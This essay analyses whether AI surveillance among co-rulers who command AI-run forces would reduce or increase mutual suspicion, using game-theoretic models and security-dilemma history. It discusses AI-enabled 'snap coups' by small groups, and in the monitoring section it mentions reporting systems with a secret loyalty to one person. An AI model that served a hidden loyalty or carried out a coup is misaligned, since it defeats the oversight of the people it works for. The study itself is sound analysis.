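# Whether AI surveillance of fellow rulers calms or inflames mutual suspicion

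## Why would rulers who share power watch one another, and what could they see?

Co-rulers are the few people who jointly hold supreme power in a state and can each use force against the others. Triumvirs in ancient Rome and the generals of twentieth-century juntas were co-rulers. If AI systems ran the weapons, the police and the infrastructure, each co-ruler would hold his share of force through AI command, meaning the instructions, permissions and keys he uses to direct those systems. AI could also let him read nearly everything his partners say and order. It is not known whether this would reduce or increase the partners' fear of one another. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on wars between states and on coups in dictatorships.

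### Three rulers

Suppose Adler, Brandt and Costa govern together. Adler commands the armed drones. Brandt commands the police and the robots that guard government buildings. Costa runs the communications network, the power grid and the data centres that everyone's AI systems depend on. Adler could kill the other two in an afternoon, Brandt could arrest them at the next cabinet meeting, and Costa could cut both off from their own machines. Suppose also that all three would rather keep sharing power than fight for all of it.

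That preference does not make them safe. A ruler who moves first catches his rivals' forces idle and may leave those rivals with no forces to command. So Brandt can have a reason to arrest Adler just because he thinks Adler may be about to act, even if he wants nothing that Adler has. Van Evera's *Military Power and the Causes of War*, lecture notes for an MIT course, distinguishes two dangers of a first-move advantage: opportunistic war, in which one side strikes to gain the benefits of winning, and preemptive war, in which it strikes to keep the other side from moving first, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967. Rulers who prefer peace are tempted only to preempt, but none of them can easily tell whether a partner is tempted to strike for gain.

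Autocrats have good reason to fear insiders, since most who lose power lose it through a coup, according to *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies* (Bove and Rivera, 2015). *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) explains that an autocrat relies on an inner circle to hold power, so its members are the people best equipped to take it from him. Both works concern a single dictator and the elites around him. Equal rulers who each have their own forces probably have more to fear from one another.

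Until now a coup has also needed many people, including officers who agreed to it and soldiers who carried it out, and any of them could refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this dependence on people checks a government in two ways. Its security forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and their members can refuse particular orders. Replacing those people with AI weakens both checks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a small group with highly advanced AI could carry out a coup that once required many conspirators. The group would not need to control most of the army, either. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening.

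When AI replaces the people needed to carry out a coup, co-rulers lose a source of warning. A colonel who hesitates or a driver who gossips can give a plot away, but a drone fleet ordered to attack would not tip off a relative in Brandt's ministry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term "snap coups" for what the controller of a superintelligent system might do to any existing political or military authority. This is still a forecast. Forethought, a research organisation, assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and its military scenarios mostly assume that armed forces have deployed such systems widely. But if the forecast is roughly right, a ruler who relied on the old signs of a plot would see nothing until it had succeeded, so he would want another way to detect one.

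### What monitoring could cover

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI systems dramatically reduce the cost and labour of sustaining large-scale surveillance. Older secret services could record far more than their staff could listen to. Three rulers and their households produce little material compared with a whole population, so it seems safe to assume that an AI system could read all of it.

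The rulers could listen to one another's private talk, including conversations with AI advisers. They could track the movements of each ruler, his family and his senior staff. They could record the orders each ruler gives to AI systems and every change of a key or a permission. They could also monitor the state of the forces, meaning how many drones Adler has, where they are, whether they are armed, and who can command them.

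These feeds reveal different things. *Defense Transparency* (Lindsay 2011), a policy brief on openness between militaries, takes up a distinction by Singapore's defence minister, Teo Chee Hean, between information about capabilities, information about plans and intentions, and a continuing process of contact through which the parties learn to interpret what they see. The state of the forces is information about capabilities, while private talk bears on intentions. Orders and movements bear on both. An order to arm forty drones proves that Adler can now use them and suggests that he has some purpose, but it doesn't settle whether that purpose is attack or defence. No feed can supply the process of contact, which requires the rulers to talk to one another about what they have seen. Lindsay argues that more information by itself does not improve trust and can undermine it. His definition of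 transparency also lets states keep weapon details and tactics secret. Near-total monitoring would remove that secrecy, which raises the transparency-security trade-off, the problem that information which proves good conduct can also help an attacker.

It also matters who does the watching. There are three basic arrangements:

- One-way monitoring: one ruler watches the rest. Costa, who runs the network, is the natural candidate.
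- Mutual monitoring: each ruler watches the others through his own system and keeps the results to himself.
- Shared monitoring: all the rulers see the same feed, and each knows that the others see it.

Martínez Pérez (2026), in *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, provides some statistical evidence on one-way monitoring. He followed the spread of AI surveillance through 65 authoritarian regimes between 2000 and 2023, and found that adoption went together with smaller ruling coalitions and more personal rule, but also with greater cohesion among the elite. He argues that elites who know they are being watched hide their real preferences and talk less to one another, so they can no longer bargain as a group and the dictator can manage with fewer of them. If he is right, Brandt and Adler should expect Costa's one-way monitoring to end in their dismissal, even if things seem calm until then. The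 evidence is suggestive at best, because the study tracks technologies such as facial recognition and predictive policing, which police forces mostly use on citizens, and the elites in it do not command robot armies.

Even proposing a monitoring scheme carries some risk. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that a person who voices suspicion of his partners makes them more likely to fear that he will desert them, and so more likely to desert him. Asking to read a colleague's messages voices that kind of suspicion. Lindsay describes a similar problem between governments, in which the United States says it cannot trust China without more transparency, and China says it cannot be transparent without more trust. Any scheme would also depend on the AI systems that do the reporting, and one of these might have a secret loyalty, a hidden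 disposition to serve one person against its apparent users.

### The security dilemma, and two accounts of hostility

The trouble between Adler and Brandt is known as a "security dilemma", a term Jervis used for situations in which the steps one state takes for its own safety often leave other states less safe. He contrasted this with a householder, who can put bars on his windows without alarming his neighbors. States rarely have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid Germany's coast and seize its colonies, whatever Britain intended. Co-rulers are in much the same position. If Brandt lives two streets from Adler and doubles the robots around his own residence, he also doubles the force that could reach Adler's door in a few minutes.

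Researchers have two models that give conflicting advice on how Adler should respond. In the spiral model, which Jervis describes in *War and Misperception* (1988), each side wrongly sees the other as a menace to its vital interests and strengthens that belief by relying on threats where conciliation would have worked. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's 2017 course notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, sensible people get into this because they underestimate how aggressive their own conduct looks, believe that the other side forced them into it, and assume that the other side knows this. Brandt thinks his robots are obviously there for protection, so when Adler responds by putting his drones on alert, Brandt sees it as unprovoked malice.

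The deterrence model describes the opposite mistake, which is making concessions to a side that really does want more than it has. An aggressor who receives a concession concludes that pressure works, demands more, and dismisses the final warning when it comes. If Brandt is such an aggressor, Adler's decision to ground half his drones as a gesture of goodwill would bring the coup closer. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that firmness is safest when the other side is an aggressor and knows it, while conciliation may be safer with an aggressor who believes he is the injured party.

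Jervis thought the two camps disagreed less about theory than about what a particular rival wants. Surveillance looks so attractive to a worried ruler because it seems to reveal what his rival wants, and therefore which model applies. Jervis remarked that statesmen might lose their false beliefs if they could listen in on an adversary's deliberations, but he immediately added that the adversary could use such access to deceive them.

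Some conflicts also escalate without any false beliefs. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s in what looked like a spiral, but Jervis judged that the exchange of threats largely revealed goals that were already incompatible. Another set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that misperception feeds, and treats the tragic spirals that arise from competition for security separately. Perfect monitoring could cure conflicts fed by misperception, but it would do much less for two rulers who see each other accurately and whose safety still depends on who moves first.

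### The strike threshold

How much suspicion does it take before a ruler who prefers peace strikes anyway? The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a simple game that gives an exact answer. Two players choose at the same moment whether to keep the peace or strike. Peace on both sides is worth 1 to each, and open conflict is worth 0. The other two payoffs depend on who is caught off guard:

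| | Rival keeps the peace | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 1 | −l |
| Strike | g | 0 |

A player who strikes a peaceful rival gets g, which is less than 1. If he keeps the peace and the rival strikes, he loses l, which is greater than 0. Because g is below 1, a normal player prefers peace to a successful surprise attack. But each player thinks there is some probability p that the other is a "bad type", who strikes whatever happens.

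Take Adler's choice, and assume that Brandt will keep the peace if he is normal. If Adler keeps the peace, he gets 1 with probability 1 − p and −l with probability p. If he strikes, he gets g with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p. Peace is at least as good for him when

(1 − p) − p·l ≥ (1 − p)·g

Moving the terms in p to one side gives

p ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

The right-hand side is the strike threshold, the level of suspicion above which a ruler who prefers peace still finds it safer to strike. With g = 0.5 and l = 1, it is 0.5/1.5, or about 33%, so Adler can tolerate a one-in-three chance that Brandt is out to destroy him. With g = 0.8 and l = 2.8, it is 0.2/3, or about 6.7%, a one-in-fifteen chance. Raising only g would roughly halve the original threshold, to about 17%, and raising only l would lower it to about 15%. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has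 measured g or l for real rulers. Fast automated weapons plausibly raise both, and so lower the threshold, because they make a surprise attack cleaner for the attacker and worse for the victim.

Two features of the result matter for surveillance. First, peace needs trust on both sides. Suppose the threshold is 6.7%, everyone knows Adler is harmless, and Adler thinks there is a 10% chance that Brandt is not. Adler will strike. Brandt knows what Adler believes, so he expects the attack and strikes too, although he never doubted that Adler was harmless. A monitoring system that reassured Brandt but left Adler unsure would therefore not prevent the fight. Second, suspicion below the threshold makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. In this version of the game, two normal players may still fight because each expects the other to, however low their suspicion.

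Adding a third player to this two-player game makes matters worse. Suppose any strike has to hit both rivals at once, the payoffs stay the same, and the rivals' characters are independent. The threshold then applies to the chance that at least one rival is a bad type. To keep that chance below 6.7%, Adler can allow each rival only about 3.4%. The more generous threshold of 33% falls to about 18% per rival. This simple extension also leaves out the possibility that Brandt and Costa will combine against Adler, which he might fear most.

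### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

The probability p measures only one kind of ignorance. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three, and the differences are easy to blur in ordinary speech.

Mistrust is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do. Adler does not know whether Brandt would remove him given the chance, or how many robots Brandt could send. Misperception is a faulty observation of what the rival did. For example, Brandt installs a routine software update on his robots, and Adler's system reports it as a mobilisation. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival believes he saw. Brandt does not know that his update looked like a mobilisation. When Adler's drones go on alert, Brandt cannot tell whether this is an attack or a frightened response to something he did.

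Good intelligence of any sort could reduce mistrust and misperception for the ruler who receives it, but misunderstanding is harder to reduce. Under one-way monitoring, Brandt and Adler do not know what Costa has concluded about them. Under mutual monitoring, each ruler knows more about the others' conduct, but he still does not know what their systems have reported about his own unless his surveillance covers those reports too. A shared feed is the only arrangement designed to deal with this directly, because Brandt would see the false report of a mobilisation at the same moment as Adler and could explain it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that conflict researchers have studied misunderstanding less than mistrust and misperception.

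### From states to persons

Most of this theory concerns states, and a co-ruler differs from a state most importantly in how easily he can be destroyed. "People are easy to kill," Jervis wrote, whereas a nation can survive a great deal of damage. He thought that the fear of being exploited, meaning the fear of losing by cooperating when the other side does not, drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. An actor who could not survive a first blow must act on the first ambiguous sign instead of waiting to see what the other does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent because the sea gave it time, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. Adler is more vulnerable than Austria, so his l in the game is very large unless he has arranged for his drones to fight on after his death.

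Co-rulers also share a capital and often a building, so one may be able to strike at another just by locking a door. A single person can also change his mind overnight. Jervis lists this as a difficulty even for states, whose leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to a peaceful course. But a government usually has to bring ministries and an army along with it, while a ruler with obedient machines does not. This suggests that cases drawn from relations between states will tend to overstate how long a frightened co-ruler can safely wait, and so how much slow reassurance could help him.

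Research on dictatorships describes the relevant kind of ruler but not forces made up of AI, since its plotters have to recruit human soldiers. Very little has been written directly about co-rulers who each command AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a map of research on how AI could concentrate power, says that far too few people work even on that broader subject and names three organisations that do, including its author's own. Much of that work asks how one person or a small group might seize power. Little attention has gone to what the members of such a group would then do about each other, although *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that a state which won a race to build superintelligence might not stay internally stable.

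## Why might seeing more reassure them?

Secrecy can make an honest ruler look like a cheat. The political scientists Carles Boix and Milan Svolik built a theory of dictatorship around this problem in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013), which is probably the best starting point for the view that co-rulers would be calmer if they could see more of what the others were doing.

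### Honest rulers who look guilty

In Boix and Svolik's theory, a dictator depends on a group of allies and promises them a share of the benefits of ruling. No court can enforce the promise, so the allies' only real recourse is a rebellion to replace him. Because dictatorships operate in secret, the allies have to decide whether to rebel without knowing for sure whether he has kept his word. If they get less than they expected, he may be cheating them, or there may have been less to share.

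An example with invented numbers shows why this is dangerous. Suppose Costa collects the state's revenue and owes Adler and Brandt a third each. Bad luck makes the payment fall short in one year out of four. Adler thinks there is a 10% chance that Costa is a cheat who would underpay him every year. When a payment falls short, the chance that Costa is cheating is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 31%. If Adler and Brandt rebelled at every short payment, more than two-thirds of their rebellions would be against an honest partner. But if they never rebelled, Costa could keep whatever he liked. As long as the accounts stay secret, the allies can deter cheating only by sometimes punishing an honest partner.

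Boix and Svolik's remedy is a body in which the dictator and his allies meet regularly, such as a ruling party, a legislature or an advisory council. One example is the Politburo, through which Soviet leaders governed collectively after Stalin. Allies who see the accounts and take part in decisions can tell whether the dictator has broken a promise or the year was just bad, so they don't rebel needlessly. The dictator benefits too, which helps explain why he would accept a body that constrains him.

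Shared monitoring resembles an extreme version of the same remedy, since the three rulers would effectively be in a council meeting all day. The comparison is limited, though, because a council mostly reveals whether its members are keeping to the bargain, while near-total monitoring would also reveal where each of them sleeps and who guards the door. Boix and Svolik's argument supports the first kind of openness but doesn't cover the second.

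Statistics on how long dictators last can't settle the matter either. In this theory, joint bodies survive only where the allies are strong enough to defend them. So if dictators with councils stay in power longer, the balance of strength between dictator and allies might be the cause, and the information the councils provide might contribute little. Many of these bodies are also weak. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, a review of research on such bargains, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) note that many ruling parties in autocracies do not outlive the leader who founded them.

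### Bohr's open world

The physicist Niels Bohr made a similar argument about states. He had worked with the American and British atomic bomb project during the war and feared a secret arms race. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he proposed an "open world" in which every country's social conditions, industry and military preparations would be common knowledge. He thought barriers between countries had fed suspicion by distorting each side's view of the other's conduct and motives.

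Bohr also thought offering openness would do some good even if nobody accepted. In a 1948 memorandum to the American Secretary of State, which the letter reprints, he argued that anyone who refused would in effect be confessing a lack of confidence in his own cause. If this were right, Adler could learn a lot about Brandt just by offering to open both men's records. But a peaceful Brandt might refuse too, because, as Coe and Vaynman argue about arms control, revealing your weapons leaves you exposed if fighting starts. Bohr had seen something like this problem in 1944, when he told President Roosevelt that states would hardly accept such openness without a guarantee of common security. Co-rulers have nobody above them who could give that guarantee.

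The best evidence for Bohr's view comes from the last years of the Cold War. At the Open World Conference (2025), a meeting on the letter's relevance today, Frank von Hippel described how the Soviet Union opened parts of its weapons programmes to outsiders between 1986 and 1989. American seismologists monitored the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Another group visited a laser facility which the US Department of Defense had wrongly claimed could destroy satellites. Even a visit to a radar station at Krasnoyarsk that did violate a treaty helped, because it set the stage for the Soviet Union to dismantle it. Von Hippel, who took part in most of these initiatives, concludes that Bohr was right.

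I would expect some of the credit to belong elsewhere.

But these visits were voluntary and covered only a handful of chosen sites, far less than near-total monitoring would. The government that allowed them already wanted to end the arms race, so openness may have been as much a result of improving relations as a cause. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr understood an open world would not have been quite in character for the Soviet Union of the 1940s.

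Ole Wæver was more cautious at the same conference. He argued that nobody can say in advance whether openness about a new technology, including AI, will be good or bad for security, because that depends on the particular weapons and defences and on whether they make a crisis stable.

### Time to wait and see

Jervis argues that inspection, like the ability to survive a first blow, can give a party time to wait and see what its rival does, because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers. He also recommends breaking one large transaction into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct at every step and lose little if cheated. For example, Adler could ground ten drones a week while Brandt sends home ten robots, instead of both disarming in a day.

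Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sequential game shows how much this waiting is worth. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game, with g for attacking a peaceful rival and −l for being attacked while keeping the peace, but Adler now moves first, and Brandt sees a report of Adler's move before responding. The report always shows an attack if Adler attacks, but it also wrongly shows one with probability m if he keeps the peace. Suppose Brandt attacks when the report shows an attack and keeps the peace otherwise.

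If Adler strikes, Brandt strikes back and Adler gets 0. If Adler keeps the peace, there are three possibilities. Brandt may be a bad type, with probability p, and Adler loses l. Brandt may be normal and read the report correctly, and Adler gets 1. Or Brandt may be normal but misled by the report, and Adler again loses l. Peace is worthwhile for Adler when

(1 − p) × [(1 − m) − m·l] − p·l ≥ 0

which rearranges to

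p ≤ 1 − l / [(1 + l)(1 − m)]

The gain from surprise, g, drops out because Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that strikes no longer surprise anyone. The table gives the highest level of suspicion Adler can tolerate under each of the two sets of payoffs used earlier.

| How often Brandt's reports misread peaceful acts | g = 0.5, l = 1 | g = 0.8, l = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No report before he must act | 33% | 6.7% |
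| Never | 50% | 26% |
| 5% | 47% | 22% |
| 20% | 38% | 8% |
| 30% | 29% | none |

With the first set of payoffs, monitoring that misreads 5% of peaceful acts raises the suspicion Adler can tolerate from 33% to 47%, while monitoring that misreads 30% lowers it to 29%. Monitoring helps if its error rate is below g / (1 + l), which is 25% for these payoffs and about 21% for the second set, so it doesn't have to be highly accurate. The improvement is proportionally larger in the more dangerous case, where monitoring with a 5% error rate more than triples the suspicion Adler can tolerate.

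If suspicion is below the new threshold and errors are rarer than the break-even rate, observation also prevents two peaceful rulers from fighting just because each expects the other to strike, which could happen in the simultaneous game. Adler knows that Brandt will probably recognize a peaceful move and respond peacefully, so he has a reason to make one.

False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose Brandt thinks there is a 10% chance that Adler is a bad type, and his system reports 5% of peaceful acts as attacks. A report of an attack raises his suspicion to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%, so he strikes, even if Adler was peaceful. If the system misreported 30% of peaceful acts, the same report would raise Brandt's suspicion to only 27%, and he would ignore it because his threshold for striking is 33%. The chance of a needless fight therefore rises with the error rate until the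 rate reaches about 22%. Above that, Brandt no longer strikes over false alarms, but he also ignores real attacks. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that, for this reason, signals of middling accuracy can produce the most hostility.

The 5% error rate in the game applies to a single action, because Adler acts only once. A real ruler's systems might issue 200 significant commands a day. If Brandt's AI mistook one in a thousand for the start of an attack, he would get a false alarm every five days on average. An AI system that was very accurate on each command could therefore still be a poor guide to whether a coup was under way.

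Time is the more serious difficulty, because the table's gains all depend on Brandt being able to hit back after he sees the attack. If Adler's drones can kill him within a minute of receiving the order, even a perfect record of the order does not help him, and the two men are back in the simultaneous game. To give useful warning, monitoring would have to detect signs well before the order, such as arming, refuelling or a change of permissions, but these are easier to misread.

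### Public and private readings

Co-rulers deal with each other over years, so Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study a repeated version of the game. The two players take turns moving first, and neither ever changes type. For simplicity, each cares only about the current round. The outcome then depends on whether a player can see how the other interpreted his actions.

In one example with the first set of payoffs and a 5% error rate, two peaceful rulers, Adler and Brandt, each think there is a 10% chance that the other is a bad type. In round one, Adler keeps the peace, but Brandt's system reports an attack. Brandt's suspicion jumps to 69%, well above the 47% he can tolerate when moving first, so he opens round two with a hostile act.

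Suppose first that the readings are public, so Adler saw the false report too. He knows why Brandt has turned hostile and that a peaceful Brandt would have done the same, so his own suspicion stays at 10%. He defends himself in round two but keeps the peace again when it is his turn to open in round three. Brandt's system now has a 95% chance of reading him correctly. In this model a bad type never keeps the peace and nobody mistakes an attack for a peaceful act, so one correct reading proves that Adler is harmless. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players in this position eventually settle into peace with probability 1, even after a long run of bad luck.

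Now suppose the readings are private. Adler sees only that Brandt has turned on him. Brandt may be a bad type, he may have misread Adler in round one, or Adler's own system may be misreading Brandt now. Adler weighs these possibilities and raises his suspicion from 10% to about 53%, which is also above the 47% threshold. He therefore opens round three with a hostile act, as Brandt already expected. One error in the first round has produced a permanent conflict, because neither man gets another chance to show that he is peaceful.

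Better technology doesn't remove this trap. If the error rate fell from 5% to 1%, the first mistake would be less likely, but Adler's suspicion after Brandt's hostile act would rise to about 85% instead of 53%, because an error would be a less believable explanation for what happened.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the conflict is no longer permanent if the players remember only the most recent move. After enough rounds, a player realises that an accident could easily have started the quarrel at some point, and he tries peace again. With the numbers above, this happens every third round at a 5% error rate and every twelfth round at 1%. Cutting errors from 5% to 1% therefore reduces the share of rounds that end in hostility only from about 10% to about 6%, and the share would stay near 6% however rare errors became. The model fits successive generations better than three people in one capital,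 but it suggests that a complete archive of old grievances might not help rulers reconcile.

For co-rulers, this is a strong argument for shared monitoring over mutual monitoring, which leaves each ruler's interpretations private. But a shared feed might not be enough to change that. If all three rulers watch the same pictures and each asks his own AI adviser what they mean, the interpretations are still private. The rulers would have to share their advisers' assessments too, including embarrassing ones, such as a warning that one of them may be planning to kill another. A ruler has obvious reasons to keep a warning like that to himself.

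Sharing has another advantage when there are three rulers. Meng and colleagues describe a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which a ruler's agents can talk to one another in a court or a parliament, so they all learn when he wrongs one of them and can punish him together. If Costa sees Adler's attack on Brandt as clearly as Brandt does, Adler has to expect a response from both. That makes the attack less attractive, assuming Costa would rather defend Brandt than divide Brandt's share with Adler.

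The repeated game assumes that the players survive to the next round. This is reasonable if the hostile act is a drone alert, the arrest of an aide or a lockout from the power grid, but not if it is an assassination. Public readings can repair a relationship after a scare only if both rulers are still alive.

### What information cannot fix

Boix and Svolik's own theory implies the first limit on the case for calm. Seeing a partner cheat helps only if you can do something about it. When one man becomes so strong that his allies can no longer credibly threaten to rebel, joint bodies collapse or never appear. Suppose Costa's control of the network lets him disable the other two men's forces at will. Adler and Brandt could watch him break every promise, but this would not deter him because they could not punish him.

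Meng and colleagues draw a related distinction between handing out benefits and sharing power. A ruler shares power only if he also gives his partners a way to punish him if he goes back on the deal. Where institutions are weak, as they usually are in dictatorships, the partners need force to do this. But partners who can use force to defend their share can also use it to overthrow him. Adler and Brandt's weapons therefore make transparency useful to them, but also give Costa a reason to fear them.

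The second limit would remain even if everyone knew everything. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders ever fight, given that fighting is costly and some settlement would usually leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that leaders lack information about each other and have reasons to misrepresent what they know. Monitoring addresses this, but it may do nothing about another cause he identifies, the commitment problem, which is that leaders can't make binding promises when nobody can enforce them.

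Suppose control of the state is worth 100, two rulers currently have 50 each, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the value. If each is equally likely to win, fighting is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 to each, so both prefer the present arrangement. Now suppose that whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time. Striking first is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56, and being struck first is worth 24. Both rulers would still rather have 50 than a fight that either might start, which is worth 40 on average. But each would rather strike first than keep his 50. No other split removes this incentive, because each would need at least 56 and there is only 100 to share. Powell (2006) stresses in *War as a Commitment Problem* that in such cases both sides prefer some agreements to fighting, but neither can bind himself to keep them.

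In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, this happens when g rises above 1, meaning that a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace. The numerator of the strike threshold, 1 − g, is then negative, so Adler strikes even if he is certain that Brandt is harmless. Good monitoring might even encourage him by confirming that Brandt's robots were idle.

Being able to see an attack coming and retaliate helps somewhat, depending on how many of the rulers are tempted to attack. If only Adler is, and Brandt would always prefer to answer peace with peace, better monitoring restrains Adler. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's deterrence game, the tempted player attacks just often enough to keep the other willing to act on alarms. With Brandt's payoffs at g = 0.5 and l = 1, Adler attacks about 13% of the time when Brandt's system misreads 30% of peaceful acts, and about 2.4% of the time when it misreads 5%.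 More detailed reports don't always help, though. If the system labels some alarms "probable" and others "certain", Brandt may stop responding to the probable ones, and Adler will attack more. If both men are tempted, deterrence fails. Brandt prefers to strike once he sees that Adler has kept the peace, and Adler knows this, so he has no reason to keep it.

More information can also make a fight start sooner. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem, because the side about to become weaker can't trust the other side's promises about how it will behave afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states and finds a significant risk that one would start a pre-emptive war before another developed superintelligent AI. Co-rulers could face the same problem on a smaller scale.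 If the shared feed shows that Adler's drones will receive a much better AI system on Friday, which Brandt might not otherwise have known, Brandt has until Thursday to act.

Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, whose leaders became more convinced that they could not accept Hitler's aims as they grew surer what those aims were. Standard theories that blame war on poor information imply instead that Britain would have satisfied Hitler if it had known exactly what he wanted. Monitoring would reassure co-rulers only if they found what it revealed acceptable.

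The rulers need enough force to punish a partner who breaks the bargain, but not the kind that wins by striking first. Jervis mentions a Cold War proposal that dealt with both requirements. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, since a rival who can survive the first blow has less reason to strike early. By the same reasoning, Adler would want Brandt's robots to keep working even after Brandt's headquarters had been destroyed. Brandt would then have time to check whether an alarm was real, which would make the monitoring worth having.

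## Why might a rival's contingency plans look like a plot?

Adler's system might correctly warn that Brandt keeps a file on how to ground Adler's drones and arrest him within ten minutes. Such a file is a contingency plan, prepared in case a rival attacks or must be removed, and Brandt may have no wish to use it.

### Why a peaceful ruler would plan an attack

Brandt can't do much about drones that are already over his house. If Adler turns on him, his best hope is to shut down the drones' command system at once, so he has to find its weak points in advance. He also has to keep the plan secret, because Adler would repair any weakness he learned about.

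Canada once planned along similar lines. In 1921 Lieutenant Colonel James "Buster" Brown drew up Defence Scheme No. 1, a plan to invade the northern United States by surprise as soon as there was evidence that the Americans were invading Canada. *Canadian Defence Scheme Number One*, an account on a personal website, explains that the Americans had a ten-to-one advantage in manpower, most Canadians lived near the border, and help from the British Empire would take weeks or months to arrive by sea. Canada was therefore too weak to defend itself by waiting, but an American who found the scheme would still have seen a Canadian plan to invade his country.

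Brandt's file would be just as ambiguous, because a defender and a plotter need nearly the same things:

| In the file | Why a defender wants it | Why a plotter wants it |
|---|---|---|
| A way to ground Adler's drones | To stop an attack that has begun | To leave Adler defenceless |
| Adler's daily movements | To reach him before he gives a second order | To arrest him at a quiet moment |
| Instructions to keep Costa in the dark | Costa may be on Adler's side | Costa may warn Adler |
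| A draft address to the public | To prevent panic | To justify the takeover |

A contingency plan differs from a plot mainly in the condition for using it. Brandt's file may say "if Adler attacks", but a plotter who feared discovery would write that too. Even an honest condition tends to loosen, because waiting for the first blow could be fatal. Brandt's staff will want to act when an attack looks imminent, and his defensive plan then includes a first strike. So Adler would have some reason to worry even if he understood Brandt perfectly, since he has learned that Brandt can disable his drones and might do so over a false alarm.

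### How a suspicious reader goes wrong

Adler is also likely to misunderstand Brandt. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) draws on psychology experiments and diplomatic history to propose fourteen hypotheses about how governments misread each other. Jervis meant his historical cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each error is, but about half of the hypotheses apply directly to a ruler reading intercepts.

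The first reason is that decision-makers fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident. Winston Churchill did this in the 1930s as much as Neville Chamberlain did. He fitted each Nazi move to his own theory, which happened to be right, rather than asking with an open mind whether the appeasers could explain it better. Jervis doesn't consider this irrational, since nobody can interpret facts without a theory and no theory explains every fact. But it means that Adler will probably read Brandt's file as sensible staff work if he already trusted Brandt, and as proof of a plot if he didn't.

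People also forget that evidence for their own theory may fit another one equally well. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway, but expected them to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. They took the early part of the route as confirmation, though it fit equally well with the invasion of Norway that followed. To tell a plotter from a defender, Adler would have to look for something that only a plotter needs, such as a fixed date or a deal with Costa over how to divide Adler's powers. Jervis recommends having someone argue for the unpopular interpretation, preferably someone who believes it. Adler would need an adviser who insisted that Brandt was harmless, but he might soon dismiss anyone who did.

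A reader's current worries also affect how he interprets a message. On 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington warned General Short, who commanded the army there, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short was mainly worried about sabotage, so he thought the warning was about that. Washington also wrongly assumed he had seen intercepted Japanese messages that pointed to a surprise attack. Suppose Brandt tells an aide to have everything ready for Adler by Thursday, meaning the budget papers. If Adler has spent the week worrying about a coup, he may think he will be arrested on Thursday. Unlike Short, Adler is intercepting a message meant for someone else, and Brandt has no reason to make himself clear to an eavesdropper.

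Jervis thinks that decision-makers generally see others as more hostile than they are. Some officials consider suspicion part of their job, and many people think it is safer to assume the worst. He gives no separate case for this hypothesis, but his account of Bismarck fits it. Before 1871, Bismarck's diplomatic manoeuvres had prepared the way for wars. Afterwards he mainly wanted to keep things as they were, but for at least ten years most European statesmen took his similar manoeuvres for signs of aggression. Many co-rulers will have a past like Bismarck's. If Adler and Brandt once removed a fourth ruler together, Adler knows what Brandt's files look like before an arrest, and may suspect a plot when he sees similar files again. His suspicion may be reasonable, since trusting an enemy can do more harm than quarrelling with a friend, though how much suspicion is justified depends on how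 likely a plot is.

Rivals also look more disciplined and coordinated than they are, because outsiders see what a government does but little of the bargaining and confusion behind it. In the late 1880s the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands provoked each other. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders. In Brandt's case, an ambitious deputy may have written the file, or an AI planning system may have produced it overnight along with hundreds of others, and Brandt may never have opened it. If a technician moves some robots for repair in the same week, Adler will probably connect the move to the file.

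When others do something unwelcome, people tend to blame their motives and overlook their own part in it. Chamberlain did not see that Hitler was acting partly because he believed the British were weak. More often, according to Jervis, a government fails to see that its rival is afraid of it. Brandt's file might date from the week after Adler's drones practised flying over the capital at night. Because Adler knows the exercise was harmless, it doesn't occur to him that it might have prompted the file, and he blames Brandt's ambition.

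Adler makes that mistake partly because people who aren't hiding their intentions assume that others can see them. This harmed Anglo-German relations before the First World War, because the British didn't like to think of themselves as selfish and the Germans didn't like to think of themselves as aggressive. Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, saw the problem but persuaded few of his countrymen. He wrote in 1907 that to a foreigner reading the British press the Empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe", with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without making it scream.

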